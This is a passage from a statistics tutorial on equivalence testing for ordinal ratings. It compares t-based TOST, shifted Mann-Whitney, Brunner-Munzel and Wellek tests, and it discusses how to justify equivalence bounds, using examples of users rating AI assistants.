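| Difference in means | 0 | 0.2 |
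| Estimated location shift | 1 | 0 |
| Relative effect | 0.70 | 0.545 |

The tie in the means depends on treating the steps between ratings as equal. If a 1 is two steps below a 2, the uneven assistant's mean is 0.1 lower than the other's. If the step from 4 to 5 is a little larger than the others, its mean is higher. The estimated shift of one point is the median of the pairwise differences, but it doesn't describe how the two sets of ratings differ, because their distributions have entirely different shapes.

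These two assistants pass a TOST for equivalence of means with bounds of ±1 (p ≈ 0.04). That result should alarm an evaluator, because three in ten users rated the uneven assistant 1 or 2, and nobody rated the steady one that low.

The right measure depends on what the ratings are for. The mean is right if a developer cares about the total satisfaction of many users and can defend treating each step on the scale as worth the same. The relative effect is better for asking which assistant tends to get the higher rating when nobody can say how far apart the categories are. Karch also prefers it because a treatment's chance of producing the bigger improvement seems more relevant to an individual patient than the average improvement. That argument goes a little too far, because the relative effect compares one person's outcome with a different person's and so doesn't tell us how many people would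 do better with the new assistant than with the old.

If a rating of 1 or 2 means that the assistant failed or gave harmful advice, neither measure is adequate, and the share of such ratings should be a separate outcome.

The relative effect can also fail to rank three or more systems, whereas means always give a ranking. Suppose a third assistant gets six 3s and four 6s. It beats the uneven assistant in 58% of pairs, the uneven one beats the steady one in 70%, and the steady one beats the third in 60%.

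### The dispute over t-tests on ratings

The measurement objection to t-tests is that the distances between ordinal categories are unknown, so their average has no clear meaning. Happ and colleagues write that for ordered categories, comparing averages with t-tests is "not appropriate at all". Karch shows that the result can depend on how the categories are coded, using an example with 10,000 patients per group. Across four levels of improvement, the control group splits 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and the treatment group 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%. With the levels coded 1 to 4, the means are equal and Welch's t-test gives p > 0.999. With "no improvement" coded as 0 instead of 1, the treatment group's mean is 0.05 higher and p is 0.005. The Mann-Whitney test gives p > 0.999 under both codings.

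Averaging ratings of generated text can reverse the true preference between two systems, according to *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022). It cites a count in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the scale points as evenly spaced and only one gave a reason. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a similar figure of 68 of 85.

Defenders of the t-test reply that it is robust. Ratings are not normally distributed, but the means of large samples nearly are. Welch's version also handles unequal variances, and a short rating scale can't produce extreme outliers. The remaining worry is small samples, which simulations can address.

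The most relevant simulations are in Fagerland, Sandvik and Mowinckel (2011), *Parametric methods outperformed non-parametric methods in comparisons of discrete numerical variables*. They compared Student's t-test, which assumes equal spreads, with Welch's t-test, the Mann-Whitney test and the Brunner-Munzel test, a modified rank test described below. The outcomes were whole numbers on scales with three to six values, starting at 0. They defined six distributions for each scale, some symmetric and some lopsided, and simulated 100,000 studies for every pairing at each of nine combinations of group sizes from 10 to 100.

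Fagerland and colleagues ran each test at the 5% level and called it nonrobust in a setting if it rejected less than 4% or more than 6% of the time when the true means were equal. The Mann-Whitney test was nonrobust in 34% of settings, Student's t-test in 31%, Welch's in 6.8% and Brunner-Munzel in 1.8%. Most of the nonrobust results came from unequal groups, as the results for the 0–3 scale show.

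| Group sizes | Student's t | Welch's t | Mann-Whitney | Brunner-Munzel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 50 and 10 | 2.05 | 0.39 | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| 100 and 25 | 1.78 | 0.09 | 1.77 | 0.12 |

The entries are average deviations from 5%, in percentage points. The Mann-Whitney test did well when both samples came from the same distribution. When the distributions had different shapes, it sometimes rejected too often and sometimes too rarely, and larger samples did not fix this.

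With ten per group, all four tests had false positive rates fairly close to 5%, and the two t-tests came closest. On the 0–3 scale, Welch's test had about 97% of the power of the best test, and the Mann-Whitney test had about 90%. On the 0–2 scale, the Brunner-Munzel test had the most power, and Welch's test had about 88% as much. At this sample size, Welch's 95% intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time, while percentile bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, contained it about 93% of the time.

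Fagerland and colleagues judged the rank tests by a hypothesis about means, which those tests do not examine. Their comparison of error rates was still fair to both kinds of test, because whenever two of their distributions had equal means, they were either identical or symmetric about the same centre, so the relative effect was also 0.5. For the same reason, the simulations never included a case like the steady and uneven assistants, where the means are equal but the relative effect is not 0.5.

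This evidence addresses only part of the measurement objection. Fagerland and colleagues studied counts, such as visits to an emergency department, where the distance from 1 to 2 equals the distance from 2 to 3. They recommend the mean if it makes sense for the subject, and they distinguish counts from ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe pain. Their results show that Welch's test reliably tests a difference in means with ten raters per group, but they don't show that a mean rating is worth testing. Karch adds that having more categories doesn't help, since the number of categories is unrelated to whether they are evenly spaced.

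The objection is more serious for equivalence tests than for difference tests because equivalence depends on the size of the gap. A difference test on the running data only has to establish the gap's direction, which no recoding can reverse. If the step from 6 to 7 is three times as large as the others and the bounds stay at ±1 ordinary step, the TOST p-value for the running data rises from 0.06 to about 0.17. A researcher who runs TOST on means can at least repeat the analysis under a few plausible spacings and report whether the conclusion holds.

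Another option is to estimate the spacing with an ordered-probit model, which assumes that each rater has an opinion on a continuous scale and that unknown thresholds divide this scale into the categories on the form. The model estimates the thresholds from the ratings, so the steps can be unequal. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke) recommends such models because, it argues, an analysis that treats ratings as evenly spaced offers no sure way to detect its errors. In simulations of text evaluations, *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) found that ordinal mixed-effects models detected small differences better than the usual analysis did. These models assume a distribution of opinions, usually a normal one, instead of even spacing, and ten ratings per group are too few to check that assumption.

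### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test also uses the relative effect but does not assume that the two distributions are identical under the null hypothesis. It estimates the variation in each group separately, so it relates to the Mann-Whitney test much as Welch's t-test relates to Student's.

For each rating, one first computes the share of the other group's ratings that it beats, again counting ties as half. A 6 for the new assistant beats seven of the current assistant's ratings and ties with three, so its share is 0.85. These shares have a standard deviation of 0.30 among the new assistant's ratings and 0.28 among the current one's. The standard error of the relative effect is

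SE = √(0.30²/10 + 0.28²/10) ≈ 0.13

The test statistic is (0.545 − 0.5) / 0.13 ≈ 0.34. With about 18 degrees of freedom, calculated much as in Welch's test, p is 0.73. The 95% interval for the relative effect runs from 0.27 to 0.82, so the data are compatible with either assistant winning nearly three quarters of the pairs.

In Karch's simulations, the Brunner-Munzel test's error rate never exceeded 6%, while the Mann-Whitney test's was outside 4–6% in about 16% of conditions. The tests had similar power on average, though Mann-Whitney's was up to 10 percentage points higher for skewed data and Brunner-Munzel's was up to 4 points higher for symmetric data. Karch recommends Brunner-Munzel as the default, but few psychologists use it. A search of psychology journals from 2015 to 2020 found two articles that mentioned it and 3,350 that mentioned Mann-Whitney.

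The choice of test can change the conclusion. *Robust TOST Procedures* (Caldwell, 2025), the guide to an R package for equivalence testing, analyses data on two sleeping drugs with ten values for each. The relative effect is 0.255. The Mann-Whitney test gives p = 0.069 and the Brunner-Munzel test gives p = 0.047, so only the second result is significant at the 5% level.

Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025) report in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals* that the Brunner-Munzel test rejects the null hypothesis too often when groups are small, especially at strict thresholds such as 0.005. In small samples, its confidence interval can also include impossible values. For the steady and uneven assistants, the 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 1.05, although a probability can't exceed 1.

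The variance of an estimated relative effect has a known maximum, which shrinks as the effect approaches 0 or 1. Their alternative, the C² test, estimates what fraction of that maximum the variance reaches and applies the same fraction to every candidate value of the relative effect. The resulting interval always stays between 0 and 1, and it excludes 0.5 exactly when the test rejects. The interval is 0.38 to 0.90 for the steady and uneven assistants and 0.31 to 0.76 for the running data. In simulations that included five-point scales, the C² test usually held its error rate better than Brunner-Munzel and had almost the same power.

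Schüürhuis and colleagues simulated no group smaller than 15. For smaller groups they recommend a permutation version of Brunner-Munzel, which gets its p-value by shuffling the group labels and recalculating the whole statistic, including its standard error. They cite earlier work that supports it with as few as ten per group, and Caldwell recommends it for groups under about 30. But Fagerland and colleagues tested this version with ten per group and found that it wrongly rejected the null hypothesis between 6.5% and 9.8% of the time on the 0–2 scale. It did better on longer scales but was still the worst of their tests. They ran 10,000 simulated studies per setting, so chance doesn't explain the result. Very short scales produce many ties, which may explain it. If so, ratings spread over a 1-to-7 scale would cause less trouble. The permutation version is not a safe choice with ten per group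 when ratings fall into two or three categories.

### Ceiling and floor effects

A ceiling effect occurs when many raters choose the top category, so the scale can't register anything better. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. In a pain trial that Schüürhuis and colleagues re-analysed, 16 of the 22 treated patients chose 1, "no pain", on a scale from 1 to 5.

A rating scale's ceiling can make different systems look equivalent. Suppose an improved assistant gets exactly one point more than the current one from each rater, so its ratings are 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7. The gap in means is 1.0, the relative effect is 0.745, and TOST with bounds of ±1 cannot declare equivalence. Now suppose the task is easier and every rater would give both assistants two points more, but the scale stops at 7. The current assistant gets one 5, three 6s and six 7s, and the improved one gets one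 6 and nine 7s. The gap shrinks to 0.4 and the relative effect to 0.655. The ratings also vary less, so the standard error is smaller. TOST now declares equivalence with p of about 0.015, although the raters' opinions of the two assistants still differ by a full point.

Switching to ranks doesn't solve this, because ratings that would have differed are now tied, and ties pull the relative effect towards 0.5. Medians are worse, since both are now 7. Small-sample tests also become less reliable. Schüürhuis and colleagues found that the C² test rejected slightly too often in small samples when five-point ratings were highly skewed, probably because most ratings fell into a few categories and made the variance estimate inaccurate. An ordered-probit model allows for the ceiling in principle, but nine identical 7s give almost no information about how far above the last threshold the raters' opinions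 lie. It is better to pilot the question and change the task or the wording if most answers are in the top category.

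## Equivalence tests based on ranks

The two one-sided tests in TOST can be rank tests instead of t-tests. A researcher who doubts that mean ratings are meaningful can shift one group's ratings by the margin and run Mann-Whitney tests, or set equivalence bounds on the relative effect.

### Shifting the ratings by the margin

With the one-point margin used so far, the null hypothesis at the upper bound is that the new assistant's ratings are at least a point higher than the current assistant's. If that were true, they would still be level or higher after subtracting 1 from each. The researcher therefore subtracts 1, runs a one-sided Mann-Whitney test, and rejects the null hypothesis if the shifted ratings tend to be lower than the current assistant's. At the lower bound, the researcher adds 1 instead and tests whether the shifted ratings tend to be higher.

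| Bound | New assistant's ratings after the shift | U | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 77.5 | 0.017 |
| +1 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 | 30.5 | 0.07 |

U would be about 50 if neither group tended to be higher. The overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.07, which is close to the 0.06 from the t-tests, and the study again fails to show equivalence. These p-values use the normal approximation with a continuity correction, as does the function for this test in the R package TOSTER, according to its manual page, *TOST with Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests*.

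The table contains an 8, but the scale stops at 7. The rater who gave the new assistant a 7 would have had to give the current one an 8 for the null hypothesis at the lower bound to hold exactly. The null hypothesis on the manual page is a location shift, and ratings on a short scale can rarely follow one.

Adding 1 to every rating also treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, an assumption the rank test was meant to avoid. If the step from 6 to 7 is three times as large as the others, so that the 7 becomes a 9, the ordinary Mann-Whitney test gives the same result, but the shifted test's p-value rises from 0.07 to 0.09. The change is smaller than in the t-based TOST, where p rose from 0.06 to 0.17.

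A more serious problem is that the result jumps when the margin crosses a whole number. In 23 of the 100 possible pairs, the new assistant's rating is exactly one point higher than the current one's. Subtracting a margin of exactly 1 turns these pairs into ties, which count as half a win each. With a margin of 0.99, all 23 still count as wins for the new assistant, and with a margin of 1.01, they all count as losses.

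| Margin in points | Shifted Mann-Whitney TOST, p | t-based TOST, p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The shifted test gives one p-value for every margin between 0 and 1, and another for every margin between 1 and 2. A researcher with bounds of ±1.01 would declare the assistants equivalent and one with bounds of ±1 would not, a distinction that can't be justified on a seven-point form.

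The method makes more sense for fine-grained measurements with equal units. In the sleeping-drug data from the previous section, the outcome is extra hours of sleep, and an extra half hour means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Caldwell runs the shifted test on those data with bounds of ±0.5 hours. The estimated shift is −1.3 hours and the p-value is 0.89, so the results provide no evidence of equivalence.

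### Bounds on the relative effect

The relative effect uses only the order of the ratings, so setting the bounds on it avoids any shift. Equal groups have a relative effect of 0.5, and the bounds lie on either side, such as 0.3 and 0.7 in Caldwell's example. With these bounds, equivalence means that neither assistant would get the higher rating in 70% or more of random pairs, with ties counted as half. A later section covers how to defend such values.

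The Brunner-Munzel test extends easily to this case, because it estimates a standard error without assuming that the two distributions are identical. Each one-sided test subtracts its bound from the estimate and divides by that standard error. In the running data, the estimate is 0.545 and the standard error is 0.13, with about 18 degrees of freedom:

t_L = (0.545 − 0.3) / 0.13 = 1.88, p ≈ 0.04

t_U = (0.545 − 0.7) / 0.13 = −1.19, p ≈ 0.13

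The study rules out a relative effect of 0.3 or less but not one of 0.7 or more. The 90% interval, 0.32 to 0.77, leads to the same conclusion.

With ten raters per group, the interval extends 0.23 on either side of the estimate, but the equivalence bounds are only 0.2 from 0.5, so even an estimate of exactly 0.5 would have failed. If the ratings have the same spread as here, a study needs at least 13 raters per group to have any chance of passing, and about 37 for 80% power when the true relative effect is 0.5.

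The steady and uneven assistants from the previous section, which passed TOST on the means, fail here. Their relative effect of 0.70 is exactly on the upper bound, so the test against that bound gives p = 0.5.

Python users can run the test in the statsmodels library. The library's guide, *Rank comparison*, explains that counting ties as half makes the method valid for discrete data, and works through a clinical trial with outcomes in five ordered categories. The trial had 107 patients on a new treatment and 112 on an active control, and the relative effect was 0.456 with a standard error of 0.038. The p-values for bounds of 0.45 and 0.55 are 0.44 and 0.007 respectively, so the trial does not show equivalence, although it was about ten times the size of the running example. The 90% interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.52, so the trial would have shown equivalence with bounds of 0.3 and 0.7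 but narrowly failed to with bounds of 0.4 and 0.6.

The Brunner-Munzel approximation may be less accurate at these bounds, where an equivalence test relies on it, than at 0.5. Schüürhuis and colleagues report that its confidence intervals miss the true value too often when the relative effect is far from 0.5. For the running data, their C² method gives a 90% interval of 0.34 to 0.73, which also extends past 0.7. However, they studied the C² test only against a null value of 0.5.

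### Wellek's test and tied ratings

The biostatistician Stefan Wellek developed a different equivalence test on the same scale. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2018) describe its steps in *An evaluation roadmap for critical quality attributes from tier 1 in analytical similarity assessment*. The researcher divides the distance between the estimated relative effect and 0.5 by the standard error, and declares equivalence if this ratio is below a critical value. The critical value comes from a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which describes how the squared ratio would vary if the true relative effect were exactly on a bound. Citing Wellek, they say the test keeps its error rate with samples as small as 10.

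This is the same idea as the "optimal test" for means that Campbell and Gustafson recommend for very small samples. With the Brunner-Munzel standard error and bounds of 0.3 and 0.7, the running data give p ≈ 0.09, compared with 0.13 from TOST. An estimate between about 0.47 and 0.53 would have shown equivalence with this test, whereas no estimate would have with TOST. Schuirmann's objection applies here too, since the test can show equivalence in a study too small to rule out either bound.

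The version of Wellek's test matters for ratings because they can tie. The R package EQUIVNONINF includes a function for continuous data, where ties almost never happen, documented in *Mann-Whitney test for equivalence of two continuous distributions of arbitrary shape*. The formula that Wu and colleagues print for continuous data counts a tie as zero instead of half. On the running data, it would give 0.42 if the new assistant's ratings came first and 0.33 if the current assistant's did. The second value is more than twice as far from 0.5, so the conclusion could depend on the order in which the researcher entered the groups.

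Wellek and Hampel (1999), in *A distribution-free two-sample equivalence test allowing for tied observations*, solved this by leaving out the ties. Their test sets equivalence bounds on the probability that the first rating is higher, given that the two ratings differ. In their simulations, the error rate was satisfactory in small samples, and power fell as ties became more common. EQUIVNONINF has a separate function for this test, and the manual page, *Distribution-free two-sample equivalence test for tied data*, defines the bounds on the same conditional probability.

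Those bounds apply to the conditional probability, which is on a different scale from the relative effect. In the running data, the new assistant wins 42 of the 75 untied pairs, so the conditional probability is 0.56, while the relative effect is 0.545. The relative effect's distance from 0.5 equals the conditional probability's distance from 0.5 times the share of untied pairs. When a quarter of the pairs are tied, bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 on the conditional probability correspond to 0.35 and 0.65 on the relative effect. When half are tied, they correspond to 0.4 and 0.6. Entering bounds meant for one scale in software that uses the other therefore changes the margin of the test.

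Wellek and Ziegler, in *mwtie_xy*, give an example that compares groups of 10 and 12 scores, each from 1 to 3, with equivalence bounds of 0.4 and 0.6. Of the 120 pairs, 46 are tied. The estimate is 0.527, and the test does not show equivalence because the estimate would have to be within about 0.013 of 0.5.

### Bounds that change with the sample size

Some software expresses the bounds in units that depend on the number of raters. In the Stata command *tostranksum* (Dinno, 2025), a researcher can give the margin in units of the rank sum or as a z value, meaning a number of standard errors. *Two One-Sided Tests for Equivalence* (R-universe, 2026) describes an R version of Dinno's commands.

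The rank sum differs from its expected value by the number of pairs times the distance of the relative effect from 0.5. A bound of 0.7 on the relative effect therefore means a rank-sum margin of 0.2 × 100 = 20 with ten raters per group, and 2,000 with 100 per group.

The default z option, with a margin of 2, can mislead because the standard error shrinks as the study grows, so the same margin allows smaller differences. For the running data, this margin corresponds to bounds of about 0.25 and 0.75 on the relative effect. The study passes this test with p ≈ 0.0498, although it failed the t-based TOST, the shifted test and the test with bounds of 0.3 and 0.7. If 100 people had rated each assistant, with ratings in the same proportions, the margin would correspond to bounds of 0.42 and 0.58, and p would be about 0.20.

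Ten times as much data with the same pattern is stronger evidence that the assistants are similar, yet the test stops supporting equivalence. Schuirmann criticized the power approach for the same flaw. Dinno warns that researchers are responsible for choosing meaningful values, and that a z margin at or below the critical value (1.645 for alpha = 0.05) makes it impossible to show equivalence. It is safest to fix the bounds on the relative effect and convert them for each sample.

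### Converting a margin in rating points

A researcher may have a margin in rating points or standard deviations and want the matching bounds on the relative effect. If both groups have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by δ, the difference between one random rating from each group is also normal, with mean δ and standard deviation σ√2. The probability that this difference is above zero is Φ(d/√2), where d = δ/σ and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The margin on the relative effect is therefore

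δ′ = Φ(d/√2) − 0.5

and the bounds are 0.5 − δ′ and 0.5 + δ′.

| Margin in standard deviations | Margin in points if the SD is 1.1 | Bounds on the relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.44 and 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.42 and 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.36 and 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.26 and 0.74 |
| 1.5 | 1.65 | 0.14 and 0.86 |

The statsmodels library has functions for this conversion and its reverse, d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(p). The reverse formula converts a bound of 0.7 to about 0.74 standard deviations, or 0.8 rating points in the running data. The bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 were therefore stricter than the one-point margin, which partly explains the higher p-value.

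The R function *diff to cles* does the same conversion, and its documentation notes that it assumes normal populations with equal variances. The formula works well for the running data, where it predicts a relative effect of 0.551 from the gap of 0.2 points and the actual value is 0.545. It fails for the steady and uneven assistants, where it predicts 0.5 because their means are equal, but the actual value is 0.70. Ceiling effects cause smaller errors. In the easy-task example from the previous section, where most ratings were 7, the formula predicts about 0.70 and the actual value is 0.655.

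Even when the conversion is reasonable, the two tests may give different results. Wu and colleagues compared batches of a copied biological medicine with batches of the original, using a margin of 1.5 standard deviations of the original. They drew 11 batches of the original at random 100,000 times and compared each draw with 11 batches of the copy. For one quality measure, the t-based TOST declared equivalence in 97.7% of draws and Wellek's test, with the converted bounds, in 93.6%. For the other, the figures were 88.8% and 73.2%. Nobody knows whether the products were truly equivalent, so the comparison doesn't show which test was right. Wu and colleagues note that the rank test can lose power when the data are close to normal, and they reserve it for seriously skewed data.

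### Permutation and bootstrap versions

The Brunner-Munzel test assumes that its statistic approximately follows a t distribution, which is doubtful in small groups. The permutation version from the previous section replaces the t distribution with statistics computed from shuffled data. To test equivalence, the software checks how extreme the observed statistics for the bounds 0.3 and 0.7 are among the shuffled ones.

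Shuffling simulates two identical groups, whose relative effect is 0.5, but the null hypotheses here are that it is 0.3 or 0.7. The method still works approximately because the statistic divided by its own standard error has nearly the same distribution after shuffling, whatever the true relative effect. Schüürhuis and colleagues cite a proof of this for large samples, but add that the resulting intervals are still too narrow when the relative effect is large.

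Caldwell recommends the permutation version for groups under about 30, for data that are highly skewed or contain outliers, and when precision matters more than computing time. The package's manual page, *Brunner-Munzel Test*, instead sets the size limit at 15 per condition. Ten raters per group fall under both limits, but neither document mentions the inflated error rates that Fagerland and colleagues found for the permutation version on very short scales with groups of that size.

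The permutation branch of the package's released code, *R/brunner_munzel.R*, also assigns the two one-sided p-values to the wrong directions. In Caldwell's permutation example, the sleeping-drug data have a relative effect of 0.255, and the bounds are 0.3 and 0.7. The output shows t = −3.90 and p = 0.9974. That t value belongs to the test against 0.7, and an estimate of 0.255 is strong evidence against a true value of 0.7 or more, so p should be about 0.003. The example's verdict, not equivalent, is correct only because the data fail the test against 0.3.

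If the p-values are reversed, the permutation equivalence test can never pass, because the estimate would have to be far below the lower bound and far above the upper bound at once. The same mistake is riskier in a single one-sided test, because the test can then support the wrong conclusion.

A user noticed the problem when testing two non-overlapping groups of three, for which the package gave a two-sided p of 0.20 instead of the exact 0.10. GitHub's *Fix backwards comparison in brunner_munzel permutation test causing inflated p-values* (2026) records the correction, which Caldwell merged into the development version on 26 January 2026. The main R archive was still checking the older version 0.8.6 on 30 May, according to a log from CRAN (2026). Anyone who runs the permuted test should first check that it declares large, nearly identical groups equivalent.

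The bootstrap version of TOST tests the difference in means, so it still treats the steps between ratings as equal. The software removes the observed difference between the groups, then draws new samples of ten, with replacement, from each group's own ratings. It calculates a t statistic for each pair of samples and uses the resulting distribution in place of the theoretical one. Caldwell suggests this method when the sample is small or the distribution is unknown, and considers 999 or 1,999 resamples enough for most purposes.

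He also expects its results to be similar to those of the ordinary t-based TOST, so a study that failed that test will probably fail this one too. Resampling cannot add information. The current assistant's ten ratings contain only 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s, so every resample will too, even if one user in twenty would have given the assistant a 1.

### Which test supports which claim

On the running data, the tests that use a one-point margin or its converted equivalent give similar results.

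| Test | Bounds | p, lower bound | p, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welch t-tests on means | −1 and +1 point | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| Shifted Mann-Whitney | −1 and +1 point | 0.017 | 0.07 |
| Brunner-Munzel | 0.26 and 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Brunner-Munzel | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

All four fail against the upper bound, so the study does not show equivalence under any of them. Changing the method moves the p-value by about 0.02, while tightening the bounds from 0.26 and 0.74 to 0.3 and 0.7 moves it by 0.05. The C² interval, however, has an upper end of 0.73, so it would show equivalence with bounds of 0.26 and 0.74. This result isn't a good reason to use the interval here, because the interval relies on a large-sample approximation that its developers did not test with ten per group.

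A researcher who wants to claim that the average rating is within a point of the old one should use Welch's t-tests and be ready to defend the assumption that the scale is equally spaced. Using ranks doesn't avoid that assumption, because a margin in points already relies on it.

To claim that neither assistant tends to get higher ratings, a researcher should set the equivalence bounds on the relative effect, counting ties as half. The Brunner-Munzel version suits this claim because it allows the two sets of ratings to have distributions with different shapes. In groups of fewer than about 30, the researcher should also run a permutation test in software that includes the correction, and should choose both the test and the bounds before collecting any ratings. Wellek and Hampel's test suits the narrower claim that neither assistant is favored when two ratings differ. That claim does not cover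 how often ratings are tied, so a report should give the share of ties alongside it.

The shifted Mann-Whitney test suits outcomes such as task times or ratings on a 0-to-100 slider, where a constant shift is plausible and few values are tied. On a seven-point scale, it assumes equal spacing between points, as the t-tests do, and its results change abruptly when the margin crosses a whole number, so it has no advantage over the t-tests.

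## How the equivalence bounds are justified

In the running example, tightening the bounds changed the p-value more than switching tests did. A researcher who claims equivalence therefore has to justify the bounds, ideally by the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change a decision or be worth knowing about. In practice, researchers justify bounds in many other ways, and several of these are based on the raters, the budget or an earlier study rather than on which differences matter.

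### The smallest change people notice or act on

Medical researchers often find this value with an anchor question. Patients fill in a rating scale before and after treatment and say separately whether they feel better. The average change among those who answer "a little better" becomes the margin. An AI developer could similarly have people use two versions of an assistant, rate both, and say whether they care which one they get.

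A developer can also set the lower bound at the largest drop in ratings that a decision's benefits would offset. Suppose a cheaper model saves 4% of revenue, and in past releases revenue fell by about 1% for each 0.1-point drop in the mean rating. The saving would offset a drop of up to 0.4 points, so the lower bound is −0.4. This partly answers Lindley's objection that equivalence tests ignore the losses from a mistake.

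Most rating studies lack the data for either method. The link between ratings and revenue may also have another cause, such as price changes that came with the releases. A small mean difference can include changes that individual people would notice. For example, a mean difference of 0.25 points may mean that one person in four gave a full point more, rather than that everyone's rating moved by an unnoticeable quarter of a point, which the form wouldn't allow.

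Bounds can also be justified by the size of a category on the rating scale. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, trained a model on old Dutch literature, trained it again to forget some of those works, and tested whether its writing had returned to its original level of similarity to them. A language model, not people, scored the similarity on a five-level scale converted to run from 0 to 1. They set the bounds at ±0.1, roughly half a category, as the smallest difference of practical importance. On a scale from 1 to 7, half a category would be half a point. A mean shift of half a category doesn't imply that most labels stayed the same, because it also occurs when half of the texts move by a whole category in the same direction.

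### Disagreement between raters

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked whether professional translators lower their scores when a translated document lacks coherence. They collected 18,420 scores from 0 to 100 on English-to-Korean translations. The coherent documents came from a single source, and the mixed documents combined passages from several systems. The mean score was 86.11 for the coherent documents and 86.93 for the mixed ones. In the main comparison of 308 matched pairs of scores, the 90% interval for coherent minus mixed ran from −2.05 to 0.04. With bounds of ±3 points, TOST showed equivalence (p < 0.001).

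One of the two arguments given for the 3-point bound is that annotators typically disagree by more than 3 points. If careful raters of the same text differ by that much, a 3-point difference between conditions is no larger than the effect of changing the rater.

But disagreement concerns single scores, while the bound applies to a mean. Random disagreement cancels out in a mean, so raters who disagree can still measure a small difference accurately, and that difference can matter. In the running data, two people who rated the current assistant differ by 1.2 points on average, so by this argument a margin of one point is modest. Yet a new assistant that every user rated a full point lower would be a failure.

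This argument also justifies a wider margin when raters agree less, so worse measurement leads to a looser standard. The Korean translators agreed little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was below 0.25 in every condition, and the usual threshold for reliable data is 0.667. Kim and colleagues don't report the disagreement in points, so readers can't compare it with the margin. Disagreement is more useful for planning, since it determines how many ratings a study needs for a given margin.

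### A fraction of the standard deviation

The other argument for 3 points is that it equals about 0.2 standard deviations, since the scores had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, and many researchers treat anything below that as negligible. Health researchers often use half a standard deviation instead, because in studies of patients' quality of life, the smallest change patients notice has often been about that large.

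In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) mention the half-standard-deviation rule, which would have given a margin of 0.44 on their 1-to-5 rating scale, but they use a stricter margin of 0.25. They trained a small language model to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to requests such as "make it warmer", and compared it with GPT-4o mini, a larger model given expert instructions. Eleven listeners rated how well each model met 30 requests. The small model averaged 3.04 and GPT-4o mini 2.92. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, within the 0.25 margin, so TOST showed equivalence.

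The whole interval lies above zero. The two-sided difference test gave p = 0.095, but a one-sided test of whether the small model was better would have given about 0.048. This is weak evidence that the small model is slightly better, but the difference is too small to matter if 0.25 is the right margin.

The only justification for the 0.25 margin is that it is stricter than 0.44, so it remains unclear whether 0.25 is the right margin. A margin of 0.2 would also have been stricter, and the study would have failed with it. The translation study's rule of 0.2 standard deviations would also have reversed the result.

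| Margin for the audio study | Points | TOST p |
|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.44 | below 0.001 |
| The bound that Stylianou and colleagues used | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.18 | 0.19 |

The conventional bounds compare a difference with the spread of the ratings, which gives little indication of its consequences. On the translation scale, half a standard deviation is about 7 points, or half the distance between the best and worst of the ten translation sources in the coherent condition, a gap that researchers in the field would not ignore.

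### Raw and standardized bounds

A raw bound is in rating points, and a standardized bound is in standard deviations. Standardized bounds let researchers compare a 5-point form with a 100-point one, and they offer a starting point when nobody knows how much a rating point matters. But they allow a larger raw difference when ratings vary more. If the raters in the running example had been less careful and the standard deviation had been 1.6 instead of 1.1, a bound of half a standard deviation would have grown from 0.55 to 0.8 points, even though the size of difference that matters to users would not have changed.

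The researcher also has to choose which standard deviation to use. The 0.88 in the audio study matches the variation left after a statistical model removes the differences between listeners and between requests. With those differences included, the standard deviation is about 1.15. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would then be 0.23 points, almost exactly where the 90% interval ends, instead of 0.18.

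Small studies also estimate the standard deviation imprecisely. With ten raters per group and an observed standard deviation of 1.1 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6, so half a standard deviation could be between 0.4 and 0.8 points. A researcher who sets the bound as a fraction of the standard deviation should take the standard deviation from an earlier study, convert the bound to points and fix it before collecting ratings.

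Raw bounds cause a different problem when researchers take them from one scale and use them on another. Kim and colleagues also tested whether 14 automatic metrics score coherent and mixed documents equally. For the MetricX family, whose scale runs from 0 to 25, they give a margin of 0.5 in their methods section but use 3 in their results table for the two versions that read whole documents. The 90% intervals for those versions, −1.29 to 0.02 and −1.35 to −0.03, fall within a margin of 3 but not 0.5, so the finding that all 14 metrics are equivalent depends on the wider margin.

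### A known effect on the same scale

A margin can also be based on a difference whose importance people already understand. Drug researchers testing whether a new medicine is not worse than an established one set the margin below the established medicine's known advantage over a placebo, often at half of it. Otherwise a medicine that does nothing could pass. Similarly, suppose the current assistant once beat its predecessor by 0.6 points. With a margin of one point, a developer could declare a new assistant equivalent to the current one even if it were worse than the predecessor. A margin of 0.3 would preserve half of the earlier gain.

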